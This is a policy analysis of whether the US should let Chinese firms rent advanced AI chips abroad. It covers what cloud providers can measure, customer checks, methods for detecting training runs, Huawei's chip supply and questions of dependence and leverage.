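The threshold also falls as training methods improve, because developers can reach a given level of ability with less computing. Nesov guesses that if Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, methods developed since then could produce a comparable model with about 10²⁶. A firm that knew those methods could train such a model in under three months on a cluster the size of Tencent's. Better methods make short rentals more dangerous, which strengthens the case for refusing them early. They also bring the same model within reach of chips that China already owns, so refusing to rent would delay that model for less time.

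Unlike the country as a whole, a firm such as INF Tech can't requisition Alibaba's chips, and a start-up that can neither rent nor buy may never train a large model. Cutting off both options would probably reduce the number of Chinese developers at the frontier, even if the largest carried on. How much this matters depends on which danger is the concern. Fewer developers would mean less competition for American companies and fewer chances for a Chinese developer to publish something harmful, but a single published model is enough to spread a capability everywhere.

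Kimi K3 shows how uncertain the effect of denying access can be. *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) relays the US government's claim that Moonshot both bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds. If most of the training ran on the purchased systems, a ban on renting would have changed little, and the lesson of K3 is about smuggling. If most of it ran on rented compute in Thailand, a ban might have delayed the model by months or kept it smaller. The public evidence doesn't favor either version.

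The objection is therefore a reason to refuse to rent chips to a Chinese firm mainly when the firm wants them for a training run it could not manage on chips it already has or can get illegally. It is a much weaker reason to refuse renting for inference. A government could allow Chinese firms to rent chips for inference but not for large training jobs, but only if the provider could tell which a customer was doing.

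## What a cloud provider can measure and see

Cloud providers are in the best position to tell training from inference. They know precisely how much compute a customer uses because they charge for it, but they know less about who the customer is and normally do not look at what it runs.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on how cloud providers could help governments regulate AI, divides the information providers can access into five categories. It draws on interviews with providers and on their public privacy policies.

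| Information | Do providers collect it? | Can the customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer details, such as name, billing address and internet address | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing data: type of chip, number and hours | Yes | Hardly, if at all |
| Cluster data, such as electricity use and traffic between machines | Yes, to keep the service running | Partly, probably by slowing the job down |
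| Machine data, such as how busy each chip is | Some do | Partly, probably by slowing the job down |
| The customer's code, data and settings | No, and they normally cannot inspect it | Not applicable |

### How much compute the customer uses

INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia would appear on a bill as about 5 million chip-hours every ninety days. A B200 can perform at most 8.1 × 10¹⁸ 16-bit operations an hour, so the provider would know that the company had performed no more than about 4 × 10²⁵ operations in ninety days, or twice that with 8-bit numbers. The true figure would be lower, and the provider would have to know how busy the chips were to estimate it.

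Egan and Heim have proposed using these records to detect customers nearing a legal compute threshold. As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes it, providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of the threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. At 40 percent utilization, reaching a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, for example, would take about 31 million chip-hours on B200s or 70 million on H100s, so the provider would need a different limit for each type of chip.

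Such an alarm could make revocation much more useful. A customer training on 15,000 B200s, the number in Tencent's Japanese deal, would reach half the limit after 43 days. If the provider told the government at once, officials would have another 43 days to stop the run. With annual reporting, the customer might have downloaded the finished model months before the report.

Counting chip-hours alone would also flag firms that were not training anything. A chatbot service that ran 2,100 B200s around the clock would use 31 million chip-hours in about twenty months, though at 10 percent utilization it would have performed only a quarter of the 10²⁶ operations. Counting only the last six months would avoid flagging the chatbot company but would also miss a slow training run.

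The larger weakness is that each provider sees only its own bills. If three providers each supply a customer with 11 million B200-hours, the customer passes the limit without reaching the halfway warning at any of them. This can happen even if the customer hides nothing. Tencent, for example, has agreements for 15,000 chips with a Japanese provider and 6,000 with Nscale, and neither provider's records would show the other's chips.

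*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) concludes that splitting a training run across several clouds is hard to detect unless providers share information, and that newer training methods make it more practical because they need less communication between machines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) advises inspectors to assume that a cloud's many customers may all be working for one actor. Competing providers are unlikely to share their customer lists with each other voluntarily. A government could collect and add up the totals itself, but only from companies that have to answer its questions.

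A company that owns the building but not the servers knows even less. It can use the electricity meter to estimate the number of chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, a hall drawing 30 megawatts could be running about 21,000 of them. But the company can't tell from the meter how many customers share the chips.

### Who the customer is

Know-your-customer checks come from banking, where many countries require banks to vet their customers and report suspicious transactions. Egan and Heim recommended them for AI compute in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), after Microsoft had proposed something similar. In January 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers to run such checks on foreign customers. *Issues in Science and Technology* noted in spring 2026 that providers still had no binding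 duty to verify their customers or tell the government about them.

A provider checking Spring (SG) Pte Ltd, the ByteDance subsidiary that rents B200s in Norway, would start with the name, address and means of payment that Spring gives at registration. It can also see where Spring's users log in from. Customers can fake much of this, so the provider would then compare the details with official documents, such as Singapore's company register, and look for the name on blacklists such as the Entity List. Spring would presumably pass, since it is a real Singaporean company.

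The check becomes useful when the provider asks who owns Spring. The Department of Commerce's proposal defined a *beneficial owner* as an individual who exercises substantial control over the customer or owns at least 25 percent of it. A provider tracing Spring's ownership would find ByteDance well before it reached any individual. That matters because export controls depend on where the ultimate parent company has its headquarters.

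Ownership can also fail to show who controls a company. Five investors with 20 percent each would all fall below the 25 percent threshold, even if one of them ran the company. Speedmatrix, which reportedly operated chips for Alibaba in Malaysia, received financing from an Alibaba subsidiary. A lender may own no shares, so a provider would have to judge whether the financing gave Alibaba control.

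The provider must then find out who will use the machines. A customer may rent the chips to someone else, and the original provider would see only the first customer. Commerce's proposal would have barred American providers from supplying foreign resellers unless the providers had made all reasonable efforts to ensure that the resellers also complied, according to Sidley's *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update* (2024). Because owners and users change, the provider must repeat the check during a five-year contract.

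A bank may commission an intelligence report on the people behind its riskiest corporate customers. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests that cloud providers could do the same for customers that rent enough chips to train a frontier model, because there are few of them.

#### What the checks cost

According to IBTimes UK's *US Wants Cloud Giants To Snitch On Foreign Clients*, an unnamed official at a large American cloud provider complained that collecting detailed customer information takes a lot of work and is expensive. The official said it would also put American firms at a disadvantage against foreign rivals that don't have to collect it. Tan expects that the cost could lead some foreign data centers to choose Chinese chips instead.

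Whether an investigation is worth its cost depends on the size of the customer. At the price in Tencent's deal, assuming the deal runs for five years, a thousand B200s cost about $16 million a year to rent. A $100,000 investigation would add 0.6 percent to the first year's bill. The same investigation would cost far more than the rental itself for a student who rents one chip for a weekend. Tan suggests reserving the strict checks for companies on the Entity List and their affiliates, and auditing other renters once they pass a certain amount of compute. That would keep the burden small if someone can add up what a customer rents from different cloud companies.

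### What the customer is doing

Training and inference use chips differently. In a large training run, the chips repeat the same cycle for weeks. They process a batch of data, exchange results with each other and adjust the model's weights, with little outside traffic. Chips that run a chatbot answer requests as they arrive, so their workload rises and falls with the number of users, and they constantly exchange data with the outside world.

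A provider can therefore learn something without reading any customer's files. *Governing Through the Cloud* starts with the number of chips a customer wants. In 2024, a customer that wanted tens of thousands of chips on a fast network was probably planning a large training run. That test is less reliable now, since about 2,300 B200s might have been enough for Kimi K3's main run. The format of the numbers also does little to distinguish training from inference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that training does not reliably use longer numbers than inference, because developers already train large models with 8-bit numbers.

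#### Tests of workload classification

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether software could learn to recognize training using only nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, including power draw, temperature, memory use and data transfer rate. They recorded these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop processor to the B200. The jobs included training, inference, scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. The software was right 98.2 percent of the time.

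That accuracy would still produce many false alarms in a cloud where few customers were training. The software caught 98.9 percent of the training but mislabeled 3.06 percent of everything else as training. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large customers, 50 of whom are training models, and the same error rates apply to each customer. It would correctly flag 49 and wrongly flag 29, so more than a third of the flagged customers would not be training models. Watching each job for days instead of seconds should remove random errors, but not errors caused by simulations that resemble training. The provider could also raise the threshold for an alarm, but it would then miss more training.

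The experiments were also small. The runs used about 117 chip-hours in all, or five minutes each on average, and none used more than eight chips.

Readings from inside the chip are also only as trustworthy as the software that reports them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided that problem by clamping a current probe around the power cables of one H200. They took ten million measurements a second and recorded 930 five-second traces, covering 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of computing. Their software told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97 percent accuracy, even for AI models that were new to it. Training stood out mainly because of the step in which the chip updates the model's weights, which does not happen during inference.

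The result comes from a single chip running models of 4 to 21 billion weights, and K3 has more than a hundred times as many weights as the largest of these. An inspector would also need access to the machines, which a cloud provider has and a foreign government usually does not.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests whether a power meter on the whole building is enough to detect AI training. The method looks for the drop in power that occurs about once a second during training, when the chips exchange results. In simulations, it detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a site with no training runs could still produce about three false alarms a day unless the inspector combined the readings.

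Nobody has yet shown that this works in a real data center. In the simulated data center, one job used 90 percent of the computing power, whereas a commercial cloud may have hundreds of customers behind the same meter. The method detects a repeating schedule rather than training itself, so it would also flag other jobs with a similar schedule.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says that power data alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modeling. This is probably true of a meter that shows only a steady high load. Gargiulo and Kulp got better results because they measured one chip's power draw in fine detail.

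All three experiments also tested attempts by customers or operators to disguise training. The disguises made training harder to detect, sometimes much harder, but they generally made it slower or less efficient, and the detection software improved once it was given examples. Kimpson and colleagues found one approach that defeated their method, but in small-scale tests it required 93 to 267 percent more compute for the same result. A firm with plenty of rented chips might accept that, but for most customers it would cancel much of the benefit of renting.

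A provider can also ask customers what they are running and check their answers. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a test of this idea using a current probe. One of its detectors is built without any examples of training and looks only for departures from the declared work. This could help detect new training methods that no classifier has been built to recognize. But a customer's legitimate work also changes, and a new model or a surge in users might look like a false declaration.

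#### Jobs that fit neither category

Reinforcement learning alternates between inference, in which the model attempts tasks, and weight updates. Gargiulo and Kulp's training runs were all forms of ordinary fine-tuning, so their 97 percent may not apply to reinforcement learning. Generating synthetic data is entirely inference, so a rule against training would allow it even if the classifier were perfect.

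A provider cannot tell from these measurements what a model is for. A model for planning airstrikes could draw the same amount of power during training as one for planning delivery routes. The provider would have to guess the purpose from the customer's identity or see the customer's data. Tan mentions the simpler option of restricting access to the strongest chips, since a company that streams video or stores office files does not need a B200.

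#### What bare-metal rental and encryption hide

The type of rental affects how much a provider can see. On a *managed platform*, the provider runs the training software for the customer, so it can often tell directly that a job is training a model and how large the model is. With a *virtual machine*, the customer installs its own software, but the provider's software runs underneath and may still be able to take readings. In a *bare-metal* rental, the customer gets the whole computer and controls nearly all the software on it. The provider can still measure electricity use and network traffic from outside, and it knows how many machines it has rented out.

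IAPS notes that the Senate's version of the Remote Access Security Act would cover bare-metal rentals but not managed platforms. The bill would therefore leave out the rentals that providers can monitor most easily. IAPS wants the Senate to include managed platforms because a customer can train the same model on either type of service.

Ordinary encryption protects files on a disk or in transit, but the amount and timing of the traffic stay visible. *Confidential computing* also protects data while the processor is using it, so even the machine's owner cannot read it. Chinese developers who rent from an American provider have an obvious reason to want this protection.

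The same technology could help with monitoring, because the hardware can produce a signed statement about which program it is running. A customer could use that statement to prove that it was running a particular inference program without revealing its model. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests such proofs as a way to check a workload while keeping code and data confidential. Customers would have to cooperate, so a provider would have to make the proofs a condition of the rental.

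### What reaches a government

Cloud providers generally say they do not monitor customers' workloads, partly to protect privacy, although Tan notes that they technically could. Even the quantities they bill for mostly stay private. Amazon presumably had a record of every hour Shenzhen University used its chips, but journalists made the case public.

*Governing Through the Cloud* proposes that providers keep records but share most of them only when the government has legal grounds to ask, such as a warrant. Providers would report very large training runs without waiting for a request. From October 2023 until January 2025, Executive Order 14110 required AI developers themselves to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations to the US government, as Rahman and Tajdari recount. Nothing comparable replaced it for rented compute until the rule of November 2026, which made providers' knowledge of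 their Chinese customers a legal issue.

More reporting would not help much if nobody had time to read it. Tan cites assessments by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, finding that BIS already struggles to enforce its controls on physical chips.

#### The intelligence argument

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets the US government collect intelligence from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad. Officials can use it without waiting for providers to report anything, and some people see this as a reason to keep allowing rentals to China. If a Chinese developer instead bought chips and ran them in Shanghai, American agencies would need another way to collect that intelligence.

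Caixin's *Chinese Firms Face Rising Compliance Demands in Global Expansion* (2026) reports that Amazon Web Services has about 70 percent of the cloud market for Chinese companies operating abroad. That market includes online shops, games and office software, so the figure is weak evidence of where Chinese firms train AI models. Most of the large chip rentals that journalists have uncovered went to non-American providers, which are outside the reach that Tan describes, so the argument supports renting from Amazon in Virginia much better than renting from a Malaysian company in Johor.

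The customers that the US government most wants to watch have the strongest reason to avoid American clouds, and Tan suspects that many already do. Those that remain may have the least to hide, or they may encrypt anything sensitive.

Even so, simple records could be used to answer questions that are now open. If Moonshot had trained K3 on an American cloud, the provider's bills would have shown how many chips it used, what type they were, and when the run began. Knowing the start date could have given Washington months of warning about a strong new model.

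The government keeps FISA collection secret, so outsiders cannot judge how much it learns this way. An agency that gets useful information from a Chinese developer's account will want the account to stay open. Intelligence is a reason to prefer renting to denying China compute, but the agency's interest in keeping accounts open weakens the claim that renting is attractive because Washington can cut off access.

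#### Privacy and commercial objections

Lawfare warned in 2024 that the Department of Commerce's proposed customer checks could alarm allies as well as adversaries. Foreign governments already worried about their citizens' privacy, their dependence on a few American companies and the reach of American law abroad.

Issues in Science and Technology replies that customer checks would not let the government read what users store in the cloud. Banks identify their customers and flag suspicious activity, and few people regard that as surveillance of everyone's finances. This answer is reasonable for names, owners and quantities of compute, but it does not address FISA, under which the government can obtain much more than a customer's name.

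Rahman and Tajdari describe their workload measurements as preserving privacy because they contain no code, weights or data. Finer measurements may protect privacy less. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers used physical signals from chips to recover parts of an AI model or reconstruct users' text. A provider that promised to measure only power would still have to explain how often it measured and who could see the results.

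Monitoring could also put off customers outside China. A German carmaker may object if Amazon installs equipment that can classify every customer's computing jobs, even if it doesn't care whether Amazon investigates ByteDance. Limiting the monitoring to very large clusters would exempt most such customers.

### What anyone knows about a sold chip

A government learns most about a sold chip before it leaves the country. Under the H200 policy of January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires an exporter to identify the buyer and describe the security of the site where the chips will go. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from the shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the license allows.

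The exporter must also describe how the buyer will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and list the intended remote users from China and several other countries. If the buyer plans to rent out the chips, the exporter must verify that the buyer will not transfer models trained on them to anyone not disclosed in the application, unless BIS agrees.

Much of this information comes from the buyer. BIS says it will routinely check the relevant parts, but a promise about model weights would be very difficult to check once the chips were in Shanghai. Because buyers aren't billed for using their own chips, there would be no billing records of that use. Even if location software confirmed that the chips were in the right building, it would not show how many hours they had run, for whom, or whether they were training a model.

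A cloud provider could supply the first of those facts, and often the others, for every chip it rents out. In the spring of 2026, BIS demanded a list of remote users for H200s going to China, but a provider in Malaysia or Virginia could rent stronger B200s to the same users without naming them to anyone. US rules thus required more information about chips sold to China than about chips rented to Chinese firms, even though renting gave the government a better chance of learning what those firms were doing with American chips.

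## Whether renting keeps Chinese firms dependent on US infrastructure

In the RAND commentary, Egan and Heim expected renting to give the United States continuous leverage over its Chinese customers. Lutnick expected similar leverage from selling chips. Both claims are about *dependence*, the cost and delay a customer would face if the supply stopped. A customer that buys a lot is not dependent if it could get the same service elsewhere within a week at the same price.

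Market share is a poor guide to how dependent Chinese firms are on US infrastructure. By June 2026 Huawei and other Chinese makers had overtaken Nvidia in their home market, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). That month Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) put American companies' share at "exactly zero." These figures cover only current sales inside China, so they leave out smuggled chips, chips bought years ago and chips rented abroad. The Institute for Progress counts these too and expects US-designed chips to supply about 65 percent of the compute available to China in 2027, as ServerNews reports. A high share can also mislead. Hiscott notes that Chinese developers trained 100 of the 103 models they made in 2024 on American hardware. They evidently preferred it when they could get it, but we can't tell from this how much worse they would have done without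 it.

Familiarity with CUDA, Nvidia's software, is only part of what makes switching hard, because a firm also needs chips. A firm that owns its Nvidia chips can keep using CUDA for years after sales stop, whereas a firm that rents everything could lose access overnight and have no chips to run Huawei's software on, even if its engineers knew that software perfectly.

### Lock-in through software

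Just Security accepts that CUDA, which Nvidia has refined for almost two decades, gives developers a reason to stay with Nvidia, but doubts that it will keep Chinese firms on Nvidia chips for long. Its main evidence is that American developers have already moved away from them. Anthropic first trained its models on Nvidia chips, then moved most of its work to Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs. Google DeepMind relied on Nvidia chips for its early breakthroughs and now trains its Gemini models on TPUs. Both companies switched without the political reasons that Chinese developers have for doing so.

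This comparison probably makes switching look too easy. Google designs its own chips, and Anthropic could turn to two suppliers that deliver in bulk. Chinese developers have had much less to switch to. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

The software has improved since then, at least for inference. In September 2026 DeepSeek released Ascend versions of several of its programming tools. 虎嗅网's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026) explains that developers can now write for Nvidia and Ascend chips through the same Python interface, which saves some rewriting. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that on December 1 DeepSeek published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend chips. According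 to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉* (2026), the system already serves large numbers of users. On Huawei's Ascend 950DT, with inputs averaging about 98,000 tokens, the median wait for the first token of an answer was 277 milliseconds. The rest followed at about 138 tokens a second, which is faster than people read.

The extra cost of using Ascends comes from needing more chips. 中财网's *DeepSeek昇腾推理规模化落地 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026) gives the 950DT's throughput as 33 percent of an unnamed competing chip's when processing the input and 42 percent when generating the answer. DeepSeek would therefore need roughly 2,400 to 3,000 Ascends to do the work of 1,000 of the competing chips. Epoch AI prices an Nvidia B300 at roughly $40,000 and assumes about $20,000 for a 950DT. If the competing chip is the B300, the Ascends would cost 20 to 50 percent more for the same work, not counting the extra electricity,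 and a company with no alternative could afford that.

Experts disagree about how good Huawei's software is. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, call it mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028, perhaps by 2027. Epoch AI puts it years behind CUDA. They may disagree partly because their evidence covers different tasks. DeepSeek's live service shows only that Huawei's Ascend chips can handle inference, while Epoch's clearest example of failure is a training run. But training on Chinese chips is possible. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, notes that the Chinese start-up Zhipu AI has released a model trained on them. Epoch AI, in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training and to use Chinese ones, at higher cost, when they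 can't get them.

Software lock-in therefore makes it harder for Chinese firms to leave Nvidia but does not prevent it, and leaving is becoming easier. It affects both firms that rent chips and firms that buy them.

### No chips to fall back on

A customer that rents compute has no stock of chips, so a cut-off affects it immediately, whereas a customer that buys chips feels the effect gradually as its hardware ages.

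Tencent has a deal to rent 15,000 B200s in Japan, equivalent to about 37,500 H100s. Huawei's 950DT has about half an H100's performance, so Tencent would need 75,000 of them to replace what it rents, at a cost of about $1.5 billion. Epoch estimates that Huawei will make about 320,000 of these chips in 2026. Tencent would need almost a quarter of them, and other customers are already waiting. Tencent would probably need more than 75,000, because Huawei's software gets less out of each chip.

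By this measure a large renter is heavily dependent, which fits Just Security's comparison with an electric utility. But a utility's customer can buy a generator, and will if it expects the power to fail. Renting creates dependence only as long as the alternatives stay scarce or expensive, and it does not stop China from making more chips. The argument that Anthropic and Google could leave Nvidia also applies to a Chinese firm that wants to leave a cloud provider.

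Renewals would provide more leverage if contracts were annual instead of lasting five to seven years, as they do now. But customers would also face a possible loss of access every year, which would give them more reason to prepare for it.

A Chinese firm can depend on American chips without depending on American infrastructure. Tencent, for example, depends directly on a Japanese provider, which Washington can influence mainly because the provider will need more Nvidia chips.

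The price of Nvidia chips inside China is another sign of how much Chinese firms need them. If Moonshot rented B300s in Qingyang, which it disputes, it paid about four and a half times the American price rather than use Huawei chips or wait. But one small deal can't establish a market price, and Moonshot was short of capacity at the time.

### Beijing's refusal of American chips

The Chinese government has tried to keep its companies from becoming dependent on buying US chips. After Washington agreed in 2025 to license the H20 again, Chinese authorities told companies not to buy it, citing security concerns, and Nvidia stopped making it. The H200 met similar resistance. Brookings reports that Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but that none had bought any chips by mid-May 2026. Trump said this was because China wanted to develop its own.

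Despite the refusal, Nvidia sold some H200s to China in the quarter ending July 26, according to its quarterly report, which 虎嗅网 summarizes. These sales made up less than 1 percent of its $89 billion in data center revenue. At $30,000 a chip, that is fewer than 30,000 H200s, less than half of what a single Chinese customer could reportedly buy under the American licenses. Nvidia said it would be hard to offer a competitive chip that both governments would approve for wide sale.

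Brookings offers several explanations for Beijing's policy. Chinese officials may accept weaker AI models for now to build a chip industry, much as they kept Visa and Mastercard out of domestic payments while the Chinese network UnionPay improved. China lost a World Trade Organization case over payments in 2012, but Mastercard did not process its first domestic transaction there until 2024. Officials also saw Washington block the H20 after DeepSeek had used it successfully, and they expect the same for any chip that proves useful. Brookings adds that Chinese developers can work around the chip shortage, and that Beijing cares more about spreading adequate AI through the economy than about having the best model.

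Of the explanations for why Chinese officials refuse US chips, distrust matters most for renting. Officials may refuse to buy chips because Washington could stop the next shipment, even though the chips already delivered would stay in Shanghai for four years. If so, they have even more reason to distrust rented chips, which Washington could cut off at any time. Yet Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have rented far stronger chips abroad.

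According to Bresnick, Beijing has told data center operators in China to get more than half of their chips from Chinese producers. Officials have also reportedly told AI labs to use Chinese chips for inference, while considering whether to allow H200s for advanced research. Meanwhile, Chinese companies use American chips abroad for training. A chip rented in Malaysia doesn't take the place of a Huawei chip in a Chinese data center, which may be why Beijing finds renting easier to accept than imports.

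ChinaTalk and the Institute for Progress both put offshore renting at about a million H100-equivalents, between a fifth and somewhat more than a third of all the compute they think Chinese firms can use. These published estimates don't support Brookings's view that offshore renting is marginal in scale.

### What Huawei can supply

Huawei's chip production will mostly determine how long the dependence lasts. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equal to about 880,000 H100s, or less than 4 percent of the 23 million H100-equivalents it expects from Nvidia. Epoch's estimate for Huawei is still more than twice the top of the Institute for Progress's range. On Epoch's figure, Huawei could replace everything that Chinese firms rent with about fourteen months of production, compared with two and a half years or more on the institute's range. This assumes that all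 of Huawei's chips go to the firms that now rent.

Demand for Huawei's AI chips is high in China. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, had sold out there by August, and Chinese chips still could not fully replace Nvidia's H200, according to *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026). In the autumn, Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, said that supply fell far short of domestic demand and urged suppliers to move faster. 虎嗅网 reports that price quotes for the 950DT had risen by 20 to 50 percent in two months.

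Production could also get harder. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. China makes little of it. Epoch thinks Huawei is using up foreign HBM that Chinese firms stockpiled before American controls took effect in December 2024. It estimates that chips with stockpiled or smuggled memory account for roughly two-fifths of the computing power Huawei will produce in 2026. Half of the year's chips use slower memory that China can make, which suits some kinds of inference. Only about 240,000 have Chinese HBM. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, Epoch expects it would make about a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, or 1 percent of Nvidia's output.

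#### Horinger and Colossus 2

A large training run needs many chips in one place, so Huawei's largest sites matter as well as its total output. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, examined one of the biggest, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units in satellite images, estimated how much electricity the buildings could use, and calculated how many of the chips Huawei was then selling would fill them. They estimated about 113,000 Ascends, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000.

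SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about fourteen times as much computing power as Horinger, which is roughly as much as Chinese firms are thought to rent worldwide. Tencent's Japanese deal alone provides almost half as much as Horinger.

The Horinger site also shows how long it can take to replace rented compute. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that land clearing began in October 2023 and that the first AI building opened twenty months later, in June 2025. It projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. A firm that lost its rented chips might find space in an existing building sooner, but it would still have to wait for replacement chips.

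The gap between the two sites shows how far behind China is at the top end, but it is less useful for judging what Chinese firms could do without renting. Horinger could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 36 days if its chips achieved the usual 40 percent of their theoretical speed, though Huawei chips would probably achieve less. Moonshot may have used considerably fewer operations to train Kimi K3. China's chip shortage affects how many firms can do such runs, how often they can do them, and how many users they can serve afterwards.

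### Does renting hold Huawei back?

Brookings argued in 2025 that denying China American chips strengthens Huawei. If that is right, Huawei loses a sale when a Chinese firm rents an American chip in Malaysia, and allowing rentals slows China's chip industry. The opposite view is that renting lets Chinese developers keep up while Huawei improves, so they never bear the full burden of switching to its chips.

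Renting can't be taking many sales from Huawei at the moment, because Huawei sells everything it makes. Suppose it can produce 880,000 H100-equivalents a year and customers want 1.5 million. If a ban on renting added orders for another 500,000, Huawei would still sell 880,000, but the waiting list would grow and prices would rise. Higher prices could pay for new factories, but 虎嗅网 attributes the recent price increases mainly to the cost of memory, so much of the money may go to memory suppliers. A canceled rental will turn into an extra sale only when Huawei can make more chips than its customers want.

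Demand for Huawei's chips looks secure in any case, because Chinese data centers are required to use mostly Chinese chips. Bresnick argues that stricter American controls would now add little to China's drive for self-sufficiency, which Beijing will pursue regardless. This seems right about government funding, but it is less clear that stricter controls would add little to engineers' efforts.

Nvidia's software became good partly because leading AI developers pushed its chips to their limits and reported what went wrong. Epoch AI thinks Chinese labs could do the same for Huawei, but that the process has barely begun because they still use Nvidia chips when they can get them. A lab that trains on rented Nvidia B200s is not finding faults in Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek cannot buy the compute it needs, according to Shan and Patel, and it has done much of Huawei's software work in public.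 This is the best evidence that scarcity speeds up the switch to Huawei, although DeepSeek was also under political pressure and one company is a small sample.

Renting and Huawei's growth can also reinforce each other. 中财网's *昇腾+DeepSeek实现推理平权 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026) describes a division of labor in which Huawei's Ascend chips serve users, which frees Nvidia chips for training. This arrangement gives Huawei customers and keeps developers near the frontier. It is probably better for China than no rentals or total reliance on them, and it suggests that keeping rentals open mostly gives China time. In return, Washington gets a few years in which cutting off rentals would still disrupt training.

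The restrictions of November 2026 should produce better evidence, such as whether companies that lost rented chips placed new orders for Ascends and assigned engineers to Huawei's software. Huawei's total sales will be of little use as evidence while it is sold out. If ByteDance and Tencent, which rent heavily, move their training to Chinese chips no faster than companies that never rented much, then renting was not what held them back. The clearest sign that renting had delayed the switch would be a leading Chinese model whose main training run took place on Ascends soon after its developer lost access abroad. Some firms would switch to a better chip whether or not they could rent, though, and Huawei has said that the Ascend 960DT, a chip for training, will arrive in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters early, according to ServerNews.

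### Who depends on China

Providers and host countries can also depend on Chinese customers, by the same definition. If a provider lost a Chinese tenant, its losses would depend on how quickly it could find another and at what price. Suppose again that Tencent's Japanese deal runs for five years. If the provider had to give up the last four, worth $960 million, and found a tenant who paid 7 percent less, in line with November's fall in B300 rents, it would lose about $67 million, plus $20 million for every month the chips stood idle. The provider would probably survive that loss. Nscale, which relied heavily on ByteDance, might not survive several idle months.

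Host countries are in a similar position. Tan reports forecasts that the Southeast Asian data center market will exceed $30 billion by 2030. If American or Japanese companies want the space, Malaysia can lose Chinese tenants and still keep the industry. If global demand for AI slows, Chinese tenants will be harder to replace, and Malaysia will have more reason to resist American restrictions. Providers therefore depend least on Chinese customers during a chip shortage, which is also when American restrictions harm Chinese firms most.

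The United States depends little on selling chips to China. Nvidia forecast $108 billion in total sales for the quarter after July while assuming no revenue from China's data centers. The United States depends more on Chinese minerals. China has 93 percent of magnet manufacturing, but the harm from a cut-off would also depend on how long American factories could run on their stocks and how soon other suppliers could take over. The Trump administration seems to have expected serious harm, since Bresnick writes that China's rare earth controls "spooked" it into a less aggressive technology policy.

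That episode is only partly a precedent for renting. Tan explains that China was responding to American controls on the majority-owned subsidiaries of restricted Chinese companies, and to high tariffs. China responded to the remote-access rule with a threat. The day after the rule came out, the commerce ministry said that China would take countermeasures if the United States insisted on going its own way (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The foreign ministry called the restrictions "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). A meeting between Xi and Trump was days away (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, 2026), so both governments had reasons to sound firm without acting yet.

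China's ability to retaliate weakens the leverage that Washington gains from renting. Chinese firms may need rented chips badly, but Washington can exploit that need only if it is willing to risk America's supply of Chinese magnets. Retaliation also hurts China, because each interruption encourages American companies to find other suppliers, just as American controls have encouraged Huawei's customers to find alternatives to American chips.

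### Would other countries turn to Huawei?

Restrictions on renting could also drive away American companies' customers outside China. Tan warns that if the cost of customer checks pushes foreign data centers toward Chinese chips, their host countries might turn away from American technical standards too. Brookings expects wider controls on third countries to isolate American companies. It cites similar warnings from critics of the AI Diffusion Rule, who thought that countries facing American paperwork would gradually turn to China.

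In 2026 China has very few chips to offer them. Xu said Huawei has no plans for a full expansion abroad, and Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported the same decision in September. Even if Huawei exported a tenth of the computing power it makes this year, the chips would fill only about one site the size of Horinger. A Malaysian operator that refused American conditions would therefore lose its Nvidia supply and have no replacement. This may help explain why Malaysia told its data centers to comply with the November rule within two days.

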